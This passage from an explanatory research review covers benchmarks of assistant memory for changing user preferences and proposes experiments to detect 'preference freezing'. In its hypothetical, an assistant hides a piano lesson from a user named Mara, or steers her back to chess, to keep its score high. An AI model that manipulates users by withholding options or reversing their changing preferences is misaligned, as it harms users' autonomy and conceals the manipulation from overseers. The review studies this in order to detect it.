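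The researchers then followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for factors such as language and time. All six measures of variety pointed to a decline after updates, but only two results were statistically significant. Other things may have changed on the same dates, and the researchers call the evidence early-stage.

This kind of lock-in differs from preference freezing, because many of the simulated people changed their minds completely before the group settled. If every assistant froze its own user's preferences, the population would stay about as varied as it was at the start, with Mara still playing chess and the pianists still playing the piano. A fall in variety is therefore not a sign of freezing, which can happen while variety stays the same.

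### Assistants that lose track of a change

Assistants that remember their users may keep following old preferences simply because they haven't registered the new ones. *Know Me, Respond to Me* (Jiang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) introduced PersonaMem, a benchmark built from conversations with 20 invented people. In one example, a fan of Italian food comes to prefer Mediterranean cooking and later mentions a visit to an Italian restaurant. The model must pick the best of four replies, and some of the wrong ones rely on outdated preferences.

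The best models of early 2025 got about half of all the questions right. Models could often describe how a preference had changed without using that change. Across 15 models, the average score was 62% for describing changes but only 43% for acknowledging the latest preference, where guessing would give 25%.

Later that year, *RGMem* (2025) reported an overall PersonaMem score of 51.86% for a model without a memory system and over 22 percentage points more with one. The benchmark's larger successor, *PersonaMem-v2* (2025), has over 1,000 invented people and relies more on preferences that users reveal indirectly.

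*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models follow a user's current preference after the user has changed their mind. The model DeepSeek-V4-Flash followed the outdated preference in 16% of cases when it could read the whole conversation, and in 41% when it used Mem0, a popular memory system that stores extracts and searches them.

A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, often failed even when it had the right information. One memory system supplied it with both the old and the new preference in almost 99% of cases, yet the model answered only 24% of those cases correctly. Xiang and colleagues conclude that memory systems need a way to find conflicting preferences and to decide which one is current.

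Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bother Me Again?*, tested agents that carry out tasks for a user over a simulated four months. The preferences concern how the agent should behave, such as how much it should explain and whether it should ask before acting. Each of four simulated users, whom the researchers based on television characters and then disguised, changed five preferences. In a typical change, an action by the agent has an unwanted result and the user asks for something different from then on. An agent passed only if it chose correctly both before and after the change. The table shows average pass rates for four models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol:

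| What the agent could use | Passed |
|---|---|
| No memory | 11.2% |
| MemOS, a searchable memory system | 10.8% |
| Mem0 | 14.2% |
| Search through past messages | 15.0% |
| A summary file, read in full | 25.4% |
| A statement of the current preference | 98.3% |

The searchable systems mostly retrieved the content of earlier tasks. In a sample of tests, they supplied a relevant preference about the agent's behaviour in 7 of 334 cases, while the summary file did so in 60 of 111. In two cases that Li and colleagues examined closely, every system had stored the user's objection, but the searches didn't find it.

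Most of the wrong choices matched the model's default choice when it had no memory. Some choices that seem to follow an old preference may therefore reflect that default instead. Even after choosing correctly, an agent sometimes reverted, for example by listing its reasons for a user who didn't want to see them.

### A stale record is not a reason to block change

These benchmarks measure failures of ability, in which an assistant serves an old preference because it can't find the new one or can't tell which is current. An incentive to freeze preferences is a different problem, because the assistant gains by preventing a new preference from forming. Mara's assistant, for example, has an accurate, up-to-date record of her love of chess when it hides the piano lesson.

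Better memory helps with stale records, and a direct statement of the current preference almost eliminated the errors in Li and colleagues' tests. But better memory could make freezing worse, because an assistant that knows Mara well can predict more accurately what would change her. Freezing should also depend on how a change would affect the score, whereas an assistant with a bad memory could lose track of any change, even one between two chess openings that Mara rates equally.

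A stale record can also give an assistant an incentive to reverse a change in someone's preferences. Suppose a designer intends an assistant to follow the re-read snapshot, but its memory keeps returning Mara's old ratings after she has become a pianist. If the assistant plans by those ratings, it behaves like one with a fixed snapshot and gains by turning her back into a chess player.

The memory benchmarks can't detect freezing because they don't give the assistant a chance to prevent a change. An assistant that would hide piano lessons from a user could still pass every test. PersonaMem gives the model a finished history. Li and colleagues wrote their change events in advance and replayed them the same way for every agent.

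### How to test for freezing directly

None of these studies trained a system only on people's current preferences, let it influence those preferences, and measured whether it kept them from changing. The simulation by Carroll, Dragan and colleagues comes close. Researchers could remove two of the three parts of its penalised objective, so that only users' starting tastes counted, and compare how much those tastes changed with and without the recommender. But the result would be hard to interpret, because serving users' old tastes well would also reinforce them as a side effect.

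A clearer test would give the system an option that people enjoy now but that might change them. Suppose that, by Mara's current ratings, the free piano lesson would give her 6 points more enjoyment this afternoon than staying at home, but taking it would lower each later evening by an expected 4 points. As before, the lesson has a 50% chance of making her a pianist, and she plans her own evenings. An assistant with a fixed snapshot should mention the lesson if it plans one evening ahead, because 6 is more than 4. If it plans two or more evenings ahead, it should hide the lesson, because the expected loss is at least 8.

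Researchers could train assistants on many simulated people like Mara and look for this switch. They would need several comparisons to rule out other explanations:

| Version of the test | Planning one evening ahead | Planning ten evenings ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed snapshot | Mentions the lesson | Hides it |
| Real-time objective | Mentions the lesson | Mentions it |
| Fixed snapshot, but the assistant plans Mara's evenings | Mentions the lesson | Mentions it |
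| Fixed snapshot, with a concert that is worth 6 points but can't change her | Mentions the concert | Mentions it |

The concert case shows whether the assistant avoids mentioning the lesson because it would change Mara's tastes or only because it would interrupt her afternoon. The third row tests whether the incentive depends on Mara acting on her new preferences. An outdated record can't explain the result, because the assistant decides before anything about Mara has changed. If assistants trained with a ten-evening horizon kept mentioning the lesson, either training had failed to find the better-scoring strategy or the account of the incentive was incomplete.

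Before the lesson, the assistant should behave the same whether its snapshot is fixed or re-read. The researchers could distinguish the two by having a neighbour tell some of the simulated people about the lesson. Only the assistant with the fixed snapshot should then try to turn the new pianists back into chess players.

A version with language models could use the same design, with one model as the assistant and others as the people it serves. The simulated people would have to change their minds and then act differently, or the assistant couldn't practice preventing such changes. The researchers would also need to control and record which messages and invitations reach the assistant, because a transcript of its conversation with Mara wouldn't show any it left out.
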